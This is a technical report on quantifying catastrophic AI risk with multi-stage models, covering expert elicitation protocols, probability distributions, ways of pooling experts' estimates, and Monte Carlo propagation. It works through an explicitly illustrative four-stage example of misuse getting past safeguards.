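# Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis in multi-stage models of catastrophic AI risk

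## Multi-stage risk models and the uncertainties in them

A multi-stage risk model computes a risk from a sequence of frequencies, conditional probabilities and harms. Engineers use such models for accidents that are too rare for their frequency to be estimated directly from past cases. A model of a nuclear power plant may start from a broken pipe, work through the safety systems that could then fail, and finish with the radiation that reaches people downwind. The full sequence may never have happened, but pipes and pumps do fail, and records of those failures supply numbers for many of the steps. According to *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025), the approach gained prominence in the Apollo space programme and spread to nuclear power and chemical manufacturing. The paper proposes adapting it to general-purpose AI.

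There are no past AI catastrophes from which to estimate the risk. Years without a catastrophe put an upper limit on the annual rate, but a high one. If catastrophes came at an average rate of 0.3 a year, a decade without one would have a probability of exp(−3), or about 5%, so ten such years are fair evidence that the true rate is lower. But they barely help distinguish a rate of 1 in 100 a year from 1 in a million. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 a year with the same confidence would take 30,000 years without a catastrophe.

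AI developers do have test results, mostly scores for what an AI model can do. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, point out that a capability score is an input to a risk model and cannot replace its output, because the score leaves out who would misuse the AI model, against whom, and by what route to harm. A risk model that splits this route into stages can use the score at the stage it informs. For example, a test of laboratory troubleshooting helps estimate whether an attempt at a weapon would succeed, but not how many people will try.

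AI risk models use the same arithmetic as reactor risk models, but their inputs are much less certain. Wisakanto and colleagues concede that nobody can break a neural network down into components with known failure rates, and an AI system may fail in ways its assessors did not anticipate. They therefore ask for likelihoods in bands an order of magnitude wide instead of precise figures. Most inputs to an AI risk model come from expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining numerical judgements, with their uncertainty, from experts.

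### The general formula

A risk analysis answers three questions, in the scheme of Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each answer to the first question is a scenario. For a single scenario with n stages, the multi-stage model combines the answers as

risk = f × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ × H

where f is the yearly frequency of the events that start the sequence, p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of passing each stage, and H is the harm if the sequence runs to its end. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, use this form at the research organisation SaferAI, which has built nine models of AI-assisted cyber attacks with it. They split f further, into the number of threat actors and the attempts each one makes per year. To find the uplift (the increase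 in the risk, or in one of its inputs, that is due to the use of AI), they first estimate the inputs for attackers with little or no AI and then ask experts how AI would change them.

Multiplying attempts per year (f) by probabilities and by dollars per success (H) gives dollars per year. Without H, the result is a frequency, in catastrophes per year. Some models have no f. Joe Carlsmith's six-stage estimate of the risk from power-seeking AI, for example, multiplies a chain of probabilities for one period of history, so its result is a probability.

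Multiplying the stages is legitimate because of a rule that Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, calls fundamental:

p(A and B) = p(A) × p(B given A)

With a third event the rule gives p(A) × p(B given A) × p(C given A and B), and so on down the chain. The stages need not be independent, but each probability must be conditional on all the earlier events. In practice, whether an expert gives the right number depends on how the question is worded. Suppose a model's safeguards stop most clumsy attackers but few skilled ones, so that the attackers who get through are more skilled than average. The probability that belongs in the product is the answer to "how likely is an attack to succeed, once it has got past the safeguards?", which will be higher than the answer to "how likely is an attack to succeed?"

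Kaplan and Garrick objected to the last step, multiplying by H. A frequent small loss and a rare enormous one can have the same product, and they thought it misleading to call the two risks equal. Their alternative was a risk curve, which shows, for every level of damage x, how often damage of x or worse would occur. A model that counts only catastrophes above a fixed threshold gives one point on that curve. Expected loss is still commonly used. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a textbook page for engineering students, gives it in euros per year and presents Kaplan and Garrick's definition as the more general one.

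### What a distribution over a probability means

Experts rarely give a single probability for a stage. They say something like "probably 5%, but it could be 1% or 20%", and the model then uses a probability distribution over that probability. At first it is unclear what it means to be unsure about a probability, since a probability already expresses how unsure someone is.

Kaplan and Garrick distinguish two meanings of the word "probability". The first, which they call frequency, is the outcome of repeated trials, and it is a fact about the world even when the trials are only imagined. The second, for which they keep the word "probability", measures a state of knowledge. They define its scale with a basket of 1,000 numbered coupons. Giving a statement a probability of 0.632 means being as confident in it as in drawing, blindfolded, a coupon numbered 632 or less. The two ideas can be combined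 without paradox in a format Kaplan and Garrick call "probability of frequency". For example, someone about to toss a bent coin 10,000 times does not know what share of the tosses will be heads, but can draw a probability curve over that share.

For an AI safeguard, the imagined trials are a very large number of serious attempts to get past it under today's conditions, some share of which would succeed. An expert who answers "5%, with a 90% interval from 1.25% to 20%" is giving a best guess at that share and saying how far off the guess might be. The probability that the next attempt succeeds is the mean of the expert's probability curve for that share, but the curve can't be recovered from the mean alone.

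Some risk analysts do not accept that a probability distribution can represent everything an expert does not know. Flage, Aven and colleagues (2014) dispute the position that "probability is perfect" and discuss alternatives, including interval probabilities, where the analyst gives a range without assuming any distribution within it. The concern is reasonable for AI, where an expert may have no reason to prefer one distribution shape to another. Distributions are still more practical for a model with many stages, because multiplying intervals across stages soon gives a range too wide to use, but a distribution's exact shape is less trustworthy than its rough width.

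### Kinds of uncertainty

The coin example involves two of the kinds of uncertainty that matter here. Aleatory uncertainty is chance variation that would remain even if every input were known. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and evidence could reduce it. Paté-Cornell illustrates both with a die. If the die is fair, each face has a 1/6 chance and only the throw is uncertain, which is aleatory uncertainty. If the die may be loaded, there is also epistemic uncertainty about the chances themselves. A few hundred throws would largely settle those chances, but the result of the next throw would still be uncertain.

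Uncertainty about chance events and uncertainty about which theory is correct can produce the same probability but call for different decisions. Suppose an analyst reports a 1% chance of catastrophe next year. She may mean that the yearly frequency is known to be 1 in 100. The chance over ten years is then about 9.6%, and a first year without a catastrophe leaves the yearly risk at 1%. Or she may mean that one theory of AI, to which she gives 1% credence, implies a certain catastrophe next year, and that every other theory implies no catastrophe in any year. The ten-year chance is then still 1%, and it falls to zero if the first year passes without a catastrophe. Most real cases lie between these extremes, and a single percentage does not show where.

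Touzet and colleagues judge that most of the uncertainty about advanced AI is epistemic, because there is little history to learn from, outside researchers often cannot access the models, and developers train these systems without designing their inner workings, so nobody has a blueprint for predicting their behaviour. They expect this to remain true as long as developers build AI the way they do now. If they are right, most of the width of an AI risk estimate comes from ignorance that research could in principle reduce.

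Epistemic uncertainty can concern a risk model's inputs or its structure, a distinction analysts often overlook. An expert may be unsure about an input, such as whether safeguards fail 5% or 15% of the time. Structural uncertainty concerns which stages, paths and links the risk model should contain. For example, attackers may have an open-weight AI model, which anyone can download and alter, and never encounter the safeguards. If the risk model sends every attacker through the safeguards, a better estimate of their failure rate will not correct that error. The two most common structural mistakes have opposite effects. Omitting a real barrier makes the estimated risk too high because a factor below one is missing, while omitting a whole path to catastrophe makes the total too low because the risks of separate paths add.

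Paths that nobody thought of are the hardest to deal with. In response to critics who raised this problem with WASH-1400, the American reactor safety study of 1975, Kaplan and Garrick proposed an extra scenario called "other", to which the analyst assigns a frequency, as with the rest. The analyst uses Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on evidence, to derive a distribution for that frequency from the fact that no such scenario has yet occurred. This evidence has some weight for reactors with long operating records, but it is thin for AI systems a few years old, for the reason given above about clean decades. Abrahamsson (2002), in *Uncertainty in Quantitative Risk Analysis*, a thesis on methods for industrial safety, counts completeness among the uncertainties that are inherently hard to quantify, and that seems the safer view here. A distribution computed from uncertain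 inputs describes the risk assuming that the model's structure is right.

### Paté-Cornell's six levels

Analyses differ in how much of this uncertainty they try to represent. *Uncertainties in risk analysis* (Paté-Cornell, 1996) distinguishes six levels of treatment, and Abrahamsson describes each.

At level 0 the analyst identifies a hazard without quantifying it, which is enough when the remedy is cheap and the decision is clear. At level 1, the worst case, the analyst combines the most pessimistic assumptions and computes the greatest possible loss, regardless of its probability. Abrahamsson finds this rarely useful, because anyone can imagine an even less likely event that would make the worst case worse. Engineers therefore mostly work at level 2, which uses plausible upper bounds, the worst conditions one can reasonably expect. This report calls the result a conservative bound, which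 is computed from deliberately pessimistic inputs and meant to exceed the true risk. Such bounds can mislead when someone compares options, because one bound may contain far more pessimism than another, and the option with the higher bound may have the lower average risk.

A level 3 analysis uses a central value for every input and reports a central value for the result. This removes the deliberate pessimism but does not show the spread. A level 4 analysis produces a full probability distribution of outcomes that mixes aleatory and epistemic uncertainty. The usual tool is Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws the inputs at random from their distributions and computes the result each time.

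A Level 5 analysis separates chance variation from uncertainty about the inputs and produces a family of risk curves. Each curve shows the chance variation that would remain if the inputs had one particular set of values, and the distance between curves shows how uncertain the analyst is about those values. For any damage x, the analyst can be 90% confident that damage of x or worse occurs no more often than the 90% curve indicates. The analysis takes a lot of computing time because a two-phase simulation draws a set of inputs, simulates many possible histories with it, and then draws the next set. A thousand sets of inputs with a thousand histories each require a million runs.

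Paté-Cornell thought only some decisions warrant a level 5 analysis, which is complex and costly, and part of her paper discusses when it is worthwhile. For the simplest AI risk models, it takes very little extra work. If the model counts only one kind of event, a catastrophe above a fixed threshold, each risk curve reduces to one number, the yearly frequency λ, and the family of curves becomes a distribution over λ. If catastrophes also occur independently at a constant rate, the aleatory part needs no simulation, because the chance of at least one in t years is 1 − exp(−λt).

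### The lognormal distribution

Experts on rare events tend to be uncertain by a multiplicative factor, such as when the true value could be ten times higher or lower than their estimate. The lognormal distribution represents this kind of uncertainty. It describes a positive quantity whose logarithm follows a normal distribution (a bell curve).

A percentile is the value below which a quantity falls with a given probability. The median is the 50th percentile, and a 90% interval here runs from the 5th percentile to the 95th. In a lognormal distribution, the 95th percentile is above the median by the same factor that the 5th is below it, so if the 95th is four times the median, the 5th is a quarter of it.

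Two numbers fix a lognormal, and the median m and the 95th percentile are a convenient pair to ask an expert for. On the logarithmic scale the distribution is normal with centre ln m and standard deviation σ. The 95th percentile of any normal distribution lies 1.645 standard deviations above its centre, so ln(95th percentile) = ln m + 1.645σ, and therefore

σ = ln(95th percentile / median) / 1.645

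The mean, the probability-weighted average of all possible values, is larger than the median because the long upper tail raises it. It equals m × exp(σ²/2), so the gap between the two grows as the uncertainty widens.

### The four-stage example

The following example is invented. Its numbers are illustrative and come from no study and no expert. It gives the yearly frequency of a catastrophe that people bring about with the help of an AI system, as the product of four inputs:

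catastrophes per year = serious attempts per year × P(safeguards fail) × P(attempt succeeds) × P(response fails to contain it)

Each probability is conditional on the stages before it. Harm has no separate factor, because the definition of a catastrophe sets a threshold for it. All four inputs have lognormal distributions.

| Input (illustrative) | Median | 90% interval | σ | Mean | Chance of exceeding 1 |
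|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts per year | 1 | 0.1 to 10 | 1.400 | 2.66 | not a probability |
| Safeguards fail | 0.05 | 0.0125 to 0.2 | 0.843 | 0.071 | 0.019% |
| The attempt succeeds | 0.02 | 0.004 to 0.1 | 0.978 | 0.032 | 0.003% |
| The response fails to contain it | 0.1 | 0.033 to 0.3 | 0.668 | 0.125 | 0.028% |

At the median values, 500 of 10,000 serious attempts get past the safeguards, 10 of those 500 succeed, and the response fails to contain 1 of the 10. At one attempt a year, that is one catastrophe in 10,000 years. An expert estimating the third input has to consider only the 500 attempts that get past the safeguards.

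Each σ is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the 95th percentile to the median, divided by 1.645. For attempts the ratio is 10, so σ = ln(10)/1.645 = 1.400. The ratio is 4 for the safeguards (σ = 0.843), 5 for success (σ = 0.978) and 3 for the response (σ = 0.668). (The lower end of the interval for the response is 0.0333, rounded to 0.033.) The invented experts are therefore most uncertain about the number of attempts. The mean of that distribution is more than two and a half times its median and lies near the 76th percentile, so the odds are about three to one that the true frequency of attempts is below the mean.

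A lognormal distribution has no upper limit, so it can produce probabilities above 1, which are impossible. For the safeguards, a value of 1 is twenty times the median, or ln(20)/0.843 = 3.55 standard deviations above the median on the log scale, and the chance of exceeding it is 0.019%. This chance is below 0.03% for all three probabilities, so a simulation of 10,000 draws would produce about five impossible values in all, and an analyst can set these to 1 with hardly any effect on the result. If the median were 0.5, setting the impossible values to 1 would be a serious error, and the input would need a distribution that stops at 1.

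The example also assumes that the uncertainties about the four inputs are independent, so learning that the safeguards are weaker than experts thought would not change their view of the response. The product rule, which conditions each stage on the earlier ones, accounts for dependence between events, such as better attackers getting through more often. It does not account for the possibility that experts are too optimistic about every stage at once.

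## Turning expert judgements into probability distributions

The four-stage example used an assumed median and 90% interval for each input. A real analysis has to elicit these from experts, usually under one of three protocols. In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), experts answer privately, then meet and agree on one distribution. In Roger Cooke's classical model, an analyst weights the experts' answers by their performance on test questions, and the experts need not meet. In the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), experts discuss their answers as in SHELF, but each then answers again alone and the analyst averages the results. Murray and colleagues use IDEA for their AI risk models.

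### Wording the question

An elicitation question should have an answer that could be observed, at least in principle. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) recommends describing a thought experiment in which the answer is measured in a way that is feasible in principle but not in practice. "How likely are the safeguards to fail?" doesn't describe a measurement. A better question for the example's second input would be: "If people make 10,000 serious attempts next year to get help with a mass-casualty attack from this AI model, with its present safeguards, in how many will they get the help they need?" The panel also has to agree on what a serious attempt is. If one expert counts anyone who types an alarming question and another counts only funded groups, their numbers will differ even if they agree about everything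 else.

The categories experts are shown also affect their answers. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, describes an experiment in which psychologists asked people why a car might fail to start. One group saw seven categories of cause. The other saw three of the seven plus "all other problems", and gave those three higher probabilities than the first group did. People tend to spread probability evenly over the categories they see. So if an analyst lists four ways around a safeguard and adds "other", the experts will probably give "other" too little probability.

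### Choosing the experts

O'Hagan, who developed SHELF with Jeremy Oakley, suggests four to eight experts, because a larger group prolongs the discussion without adding much knowledge. He would leave out people who will not listen or who will defer to a colleague on the panel. An eminent expert with fixed views can send written evidence instead.

The facilitator should also record any interests the experts have in the outcome. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) reports an elicitation for a trial of a new diagnostic test, in which two of the three experts had helped write the trial's funding application. AI panels will often have this problem, since the people who know a model's safeguards best tend to work for its developer. A multi-stage model may also need a different panel for each stage, because someone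 who can judge how often a safeguard fails may know nothing about how fast a health authority contains an outbreak.

### Asking for the numbers

An expert's answers can shift towards any number the facilitator mentions, an effect called anchoring. O'Hagan tested this by asking people on his courses for the probability that the 2011 census counted more than 8 million Muslims in England and Wales, and the probability that it counted more than 2 million. Some answered the 8 million question first, and they gave higher probabilities, on average, to both questions than those who started with 2 million. In SHELF, the expert therefore provides all the numbers, starting with the lowest and highest plausible values, then the median, and then the quartiles, which split each half of the distribution into two equally likely parts.

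SHELF uses quartiles because people are poor at judging small probabilities. When O'Hagan asked another group how long a taxi ride to Heathrow might take, their first answers averaged about 90 minutes whether he asked for a limit they were 95% sure of or one they were "almost sure" of. In Cooke's model, however, experts usually give 5th and 95th percentiles.

A risk model requires the tail of the distribution, and an analyst who has only quartiles must extrapolate to it. For example, the illustrative input for attempts has a median of 1 a year. If an expert puts the upper quartile at 2, a lognormal distribution has its 95th percentile at 5.4. If the expert puts it at 3, the 95th percentile is 14.6. Few experts could justify choosing 3 over 2, so neither method avoids the difficulty of estimating the tail.

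In IDEA, the expert gives a low value, a high value, a best value and the probability that the truth lies between the low and the high. The analyst then converts all the intervals to the same confidence level. Suppose an expert gives 0.2 to 5 attempts a year with 70% confidence, and the analyst fits a lognormal distribution with a median of 1. The central 70% of a normal distribution lies within 1.036 standard deviations of the mean, so the log of the rate has standard deviation σ = ln(5)/1.036 = 1.55, and the 90% interval runs from 0.08 to 13 attempts a year.

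The "best" value also needs a definition. Murray and colleagues treat it as the mode, the most likely value, but experts may have the median or the mean in mind. In the illustrative distribution for attempts, the mode is 0.14, the median 1 and the mean 2.66. An analyst who mistook an expert's median for the mode would make a large error before running any simulation. Asking experts for "a value that the truth is equally likely to be above or below" avoids the problem.

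### Discussing and asking again

After the experts have answered privately, a SHELF facilitator shows the group their responses and asks why the answers differ. The experts have read and added to a dossier of evidence beforehand, which keeps the discussion from depending on whichever study someone remembers best. They do not have to agree by the end. The facilitator asks them what a rational impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion, and fits the final distribution to that answer.

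Discussion among experts can correct misunderstandings. In the diagnostic-test elicitation, Expert 1 gave answers far from those of the other two experts on four of the ten test questions. Those four asked for a number of people out of 100,000, while the other six asked for percentages. Williams and colleagues suspect that the change of scale caused the disagreement, because the experts' views moved closer when they discussed the questions.

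Group discussion can also make experts overconfident. A senior or forceful member may dominate, and the wish for consensus can narrow the resulting distribution. The SHELF distributions in that elicitation were narrower than the mathematical averages, which could mean that the experts had learned from each other or that they had become overconfident together. The University of Sheffield, where SHELF originated, considers that an untrained facilitator who follows the documentation carefully can run a competent session, but O'Hagan holds that the facilitator's expertise matters as much as the experts'.

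To reduce this pressure, IDEA does not seek a consensus. *A practical guide to structured expert elicitation using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, 2017) describes it as a modified version of Delphi, an older method in which experts revise their answers after seeing an anonymous summary of the group's answers. IDEA can be run remotely, which keeps it affordable.

| Protocol | Discussion | Final answers | Combination |
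|---|---|---|---|
| SHELF | Yes, with a facilitator | One agreed distribution | The group's own judgement |
| IDEA | Yes, between two rounds | Each expert separately | An average, usually with equal weights |
| Cooke's classical model | Not required | Each expert separately | An average weighted by test performance |

### Fitting a distribution

Two or three numbers do not determine a distribution, so the analyst has to choose a shape. Four are common for probabilities.

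A beta distribution lies between 0 and 1, with a density proportional to xᵃ⁻¹(1−x)ᵇ⁻¹, where a and b set its centre and width. A PERT distribution is a beta rescaled to lie between a minimum and a maximum, with a mean of (minimum + 4 × mode + maximum)/6. A lognormal has no upper limit, as the four-stage example showed. In a logit-normal, the logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1−p)), follows a normal distribution. It resembles a lognormal when p is small but cannot exceed 1.

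The table shows all four distributions fitted to the illustrative safeguards input. The beta, lognormal and logit-normal match the input's median of 5% and 95th percentile of 20%. The PERT uses 5% as the mode and the ends of the 90% interval as hard limits, which is a common misuse.

| Shape (illustrative input) | 5th percentile | Mean | Value exceeded 1 time in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | 1.25% | 7.1% | 68% |
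| Logit-normal | 1.1% | 7.0% | 50% |
| Beta (a = 1, b = 13.5) | 0.4% | 6.9% | 40% |
| PERT | above 1.25% | 6.9% | below 20% |

The distributions have nearly the same means but very different upper tails. The PERT rules out every value above 20%, although the expert gave a 5% chance that the value is higher. If an analyst uses a PERT, the experts need to give absolute limits. For small probabilities, the logit-normal is a safe default because it keeps the multiplicative spread of the lognormal and cannot produce a probability above 100%.

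### Combining the experts

The linear pool is the weighted average of the experts' distributions:

f(x) = w₁f₁(x) + … + wₙfₙ(x)

Here fᵢ is the distribution of expert i, and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. Each run of a Monte Carlo simulation picks an expert at random, with probability equal to that expert's weight, and draws a value from that expert's distribution.

The log-linear pool multiplies the distributions instead:

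f(x) = k × f₁(x)^w₁ × … × fₙ(x)^wₙ

The constant k makes the total probability 1. For a yes-or-no event with equally weighted experts, this pooling method amounts to taking the geometric mean of their odds. The analyst converts each probability p into odds, p/(1−p), multiplies the n experts' odds together, takes the nth root, and converts the result back into a probability.

Very low estimates affect the geometric pool more than the linear pool. If, again with invented numbers, one expert gives an event a 1% chance and another gives it 20%, the linear pool is 10.5% and the geometric mean of odds is 4.8%. If the lower estimate is 0.01% instead of 1%, the linear pool is still 10%, but the geometric pool falls to 0.5%. If it is zero, the geometric pool is zero regardless of the other estimate. Analysts disagree about which pool suits risk estimates. The linear pool preserves the influence of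 a single expert's high estimate, while the geometric pool better reflects a very low estimate that an expert has good reasons for.

When whole distributions are pooled, the choice of pooling method also changes the width of the result. Suppose two experts give 90% intervals of 0.01 to 1 and 1 to 100 attempts a year, both lognormal. Their log-linear pool is the illustrative input in the example, with a 90% interval of 0.1 to 10 and a mean of 2.66. On a log scale, it is no wider than either expert's distribution, even though the experts' medians differ by a factor of 100. Their linear pool has a 90% interval of 0.017 to 60 and a mean of 13.

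The linear pool may have two humps with little probability between them. Williams and colleagues found such shapes in their trial and thought them implausible as any single person's belief, but the two humps accurately show a decision maker that the panel is divided.

Averaging the experts' percentiles is a mistake, although it looks like a linear pool. Cooke and colleagues give an example in which one expert's 90% interval is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11. Averaging the endpoints gives 5 to 6, which is as narrow as either expert's interval, yet both experts think it very unlikely to contain the true value.

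### Cooke's performance weights

In Cooke's model the experts also answer seed questions, whose true answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. Each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. Over many questions, an accurate expert should find 5% of the true values below the 5th percentile, 45% between the 5th and the median, 45% between the median and the 95th, and 5% above it. With q questions, the analyst compares these expected shares pᵢ with the observed shares sᵢ by computing

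D = 2q × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

The calibration score is the probability that an accurate expert would get a D at least this large by chance. Analysts approximate this probability using a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

Three invented experts each answer ten seed questions. Ana's counts of true values in the four ranges, from lowest to highest, are 1, 4, 5 and 0, and she scores 0.68. Ben's counts are 2, 3, 3 and 2, so his 90% intervals missed the true value four times, and he scores 0.10. Carla's counts are 0, 3, 3 and 4. Her intervals also missed four times, but the true value was above the interval each time, and she scores 0.008.

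An expert's weight is the calibration score multiplied by an information score, which rewards narrow distributions. Experts whose calibration falls below a cutoff get no weight. Calibration usually dominates the product. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, found that the best and worst experts in a study differed in calibration by a factor of 890,000 on average (geometric mean), whereas even a twofold difference in information is notable. An expert therefore cannot gain much by giving narrow intervals that miss the true values.

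### Whether performance weights work

A fair test has to use questions that were not used to set the weights. Colson and Cooke took 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, set the weights on 80% of each study's seed questions, and scored the combined distribution on the rest. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 of the 33. Cooke and colleagues later extended the comparison to 49 studies with 530 experts, and performance weights did better in 42. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of performance weights doing better in 42 or more studies would be about 2 in 10 million.

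Performance weights improve on equal weights by producing narrower, more informative distributions. On the held-out questions in the 49 studies, their average calibration score was slightly worse (0.43, against 0.54 for equal weights). The gain also depends on the panel. The combined score for performance weights, calibration times information, was about 2.1 times that of equal weights when the best expert had a calibration score above 0.5, and only 1.2 times when no expert did.

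Earlier tests were less favourable to performance weights. Clemen found that they beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance, and Lin and Cheng found no significant difference across 40 studies. Both removed one seed question at a time and predicted it using weights calculated from the others. Colson and Cooke object that this favours equal weights, because removing a question that an expert answered badly raises that expert's weight in predicting it. The objection is sound, but Cooke is defending a method he invented. O'Hagan, who has a rival framework, adds that all these tests predict other seed questions, and that nobody has tested the predictions the studies were meant to provide.

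The diagnostic-test elicitation shows how unstable the weights can be. Cooke's method gave Expert 1 no weight and the other two experts 52% and 48%. Without the four questions about numbers out of 100,000, Expert 1 would have had the largest weight, 45%. The scoring may therefore have excluded Expert 1 for misreading a scale, whereas discussion brought the same expert back into line with the panel. SHELF scored best on two of the three measures and Cooke's method on the third, but three experts and ten questions are too few to show which protocol is better. Hemming has shown how to combine IDEA's discussion with Cooke's weights, which would give experts a chance to correct such mistakes.

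For a panel on AI risk, equal weights are a reasonable default unless someone can write at least ten good seed questions. Asking experts for whole distributions matters more than weighting them by performance. In the 49 studies, averaging the experts' medians gave errors 1.46 times as large as those from the median of an equally weighted linear pool, and 1.65 times as large as those from the median of a performance-weighted pool, so most of the improvement came without performance weighting.

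### How often the intervals miss

Experts usually give intervals that are too narrow. O'Hagan reports that in studies where people gave 95% intervals, perhaps as few as 65% of the intervals contained the true value. Some of those studies may overstate the problem, because researchers tend to choose quiz questions with surprising answers. In Cooke's studies, though, professionals answered questions about their own fields, and about three-quarters of the 530 experts had calibration scores below 0.05, the usual threshold for rejecting a statistical hypothesis.

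The example shows what this does to a risk model. The illustrative 90% interval for attempts is 0.1 to 10 a year. Suppose that intervals like it hold the truth only 60% of the time. A central 60% interval reaches 0.842 standard deviations either side of the centre, where a 90% interval reaches 1.645. The standard deviation on the log scale is then

σ = ln(10)/0.842 = 2.74

instead of 1.40. The median is still 1 attempt a year, but the mean, exp(σ²/2), rises from 2.7 to 42. The corrected 90% interval runs from 0.011 to 90. Nobody has learned anything about attackers, yet the expected number of attacks is 16 times higher.

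This result is a reason for caution about the lognormal as much as about the experts. In the widened distribution, two-thirds of the mean comes from the top 1% of values, all of them above 580 attempts a year. No expert in the example gave a judgement about values that high, so that part of the distribution comes from the lognormal formula alone. If the analyst decides that more than 1,000 serious attempts a year is impossible and sets higher values to 1,000, the mean drops from 42 to 23. With a cap of 100, it drops to 11. In the original distribution, a cap of 100 lowers the mean only from 2.66 to 2.64.

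An analyst with a wide lognormal input should therefore ask the experts directly about the far tail. They can discuss a question such as "Could there be 500 serious attempts in a year, and what would the world look like if there were?" Rerunning the model with every interval widened as above also helps.

### AI experts and language models

The studies that Cooke and colleagues highlight cover subjects such as volcanoes, ice sheets, food-borne disease and reactor safety, so they are weak evidence of how well AI experts judge AI. An AI panel can provide some evidence of its own by answering seed questions about quantities that will soon be known, such as next quarter's benchmark scores or the number of jailbreaks that a planned red-team exercise will find. These questions test judgement about capabilities and safeguards, but they provide little evidence about whether the same experts can estimate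 the number of attackers. Good seed questions about attackers are harder to find.

Few people are experts on both AI and a particular hazard, so Murray and colleagues have explored using language models as substitute estimators, after checking them against human experts. The 2024 paper *Had enough of experts?* also puts elicitation questions to language models, separately and with no discussion between them. Seed questions could test these models as they test people, but a model may have seen the answers to questions about the past in its training data. Only questions about events after its training give a fair score.

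Asking one language model fifty times is not equivalent to asking a panel of fifty experts, because averaging its answers gives a steadier estimate but doesn't remove any error they all share. Human experts who read the same papers can also share errors, though it is unclear how serious the problem is. Williams and colleagues cite research by Wilson as finding correlations of 0.67 or more between experts' errors in 93% of studies, while Cooke and colleagues cite the same line of research as showing that very few experts have large correlations. If experts' errors are correlated, a larger panel gives a smoother distribution that may still be centred on the wrong value.

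## Carrying uncertainty through the stages

Once every input has a distribution, the analyst needs the distribution of their product. Multiplying the upper ends of the four 90% intervals gives far too high a figure, because independent inputs seldom all run high at once. Monte Carlo simulation avoids this by drawing the inputs at random, so that each combination turns up about as often as it should. For the four-stage example, whose numbers are all illustrative, the procedure is:

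1. Draw a random number between 0 and 1 for each input and read it as a percentile. Suppose the four numbers are 0.62, 0.30, 0.91 and 0.47.
2. Look up each input at its percentile. Here that gives 1.53 attempts a year, a 3.21% chance that the safeguards fail, a 7.43% chance that the attempt succeeds and a 9.51% chance that the response fails.
3. Set any probability above 1 to 1, and count how often this happens.
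4. Multiply the four values, which gives 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ catastrophes a year.
5. Store the four inputs and the result together as one row.
6. Repeat until there are 10,000 rows, then sort the results. The 500th from the bottom estimates the 5th percentile, the 5,000th the median and the 9,500th the 95th percentile. The average of all 10,000 estimates the mean.

### The exact answer for the example

The example uses lognormal inputs partly because they allow a check. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and a sum of independent normal variables is normal, so the product is lognormal too. Its variance on the log scale is the sum of the four squared σ values:

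1.960 + 0.710 + 0.957 + 0.446 = 4.07

The square root is σ = 2.02. The formulas given earlier for a single lognormal then supply everything else.

| Catastrophes per year (illustrative) | Value | Equivalent to one in |
|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 280,000 years |
| Median | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 years |
| Mean | 7.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 1,300 years |
| 95th percentile | 2.8 × 10⁻³ | 360 years |

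The 90% interval spans a factor of about 760, although the widest input spans a factor of only 100. The mean is nearly eight times the median.

A real model will have inputs of other shapes and no exact answer, but the analyst can still test the code by replacing every input with a lognormal for one run and comparing the output with the formula. If they differ by more than the simulation error, the code has a bug. For independent inputs of any shape, the analyst can also check that the mean of the product equals the product of the means.

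A reviewer can also carry uncertainty through the stages without random numbers. *On the method of discrete probability distributions in risk and reliability calculations* (1981) proposes replacing each distribution with a short list of values and doing the arithmetic on the lists. Decision analysts often give the median a weight of 0.63 and the 5th and 95th percentiles 0.185 each. With four inputs, this gives 81 combinations, few enough for a spreadsheet. Their weighted average is 7.0 × 10⁻⁴, which is 8% below the exact mean and about as close as 10,000 random draws usually get.

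### How many runs are enough

The average of N independent draws has a standard deviation equal to that of a single draw divided by √N. For a lognormal, the standard deviation of a single draw, as a multiple of the mean, is

√(exp(σ²) − 1) = √(58.8 − 1) = 7.6

With 10,000 runs, √N is 100, so the simulated mean has a standard error of 7.6%. Reducing the error to 1% would take about 580,000 runs. That takes seconds if each run only multiplies four numbers, but it may be impractical if each run requires a slow simulation of an epidemic or a power grid.

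The mean is hard to estimate because a few runs account for much of it. In the example, the top 1% of runs contribute 38% of the mean. More than half of 10,000-run simulations will therefore slightly underestimate the true mean, and an occasional one will greatly overestimate it. Percentiles are easier to estimate. With 10,000 runs, the standard error is about 2.5% for the median and 4.3% for the 95th percentile.

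Extra runs reduce only the simulation error. They would not narrow the 90% interval, whose ends differ by a factor of 760, because that spread comes from the experts' estimates. The US Environmental Protection Agency accepts Monte Carlo analysis as a viable tool "given adequate supporting data and credible assumptions", both of which are harder to get in AI risk than computing time.

### Latin hypercube sampling

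Random draws cover an input's distribution unevenly. In 10,000 draws of the attempts input, about 500 should exceed the 95th percentile, but the actual number will often be 480 or 520. Latin hypercube sampling removes this error. The analyst divides each input's distribution into N slices of equal probability, draws one value from each slice, and shuffles each input's values separately before combining them into N runs. With 10,000 runs, exactly 500 have attempts above the 95th percentile, and the same holds for the other three inputs.

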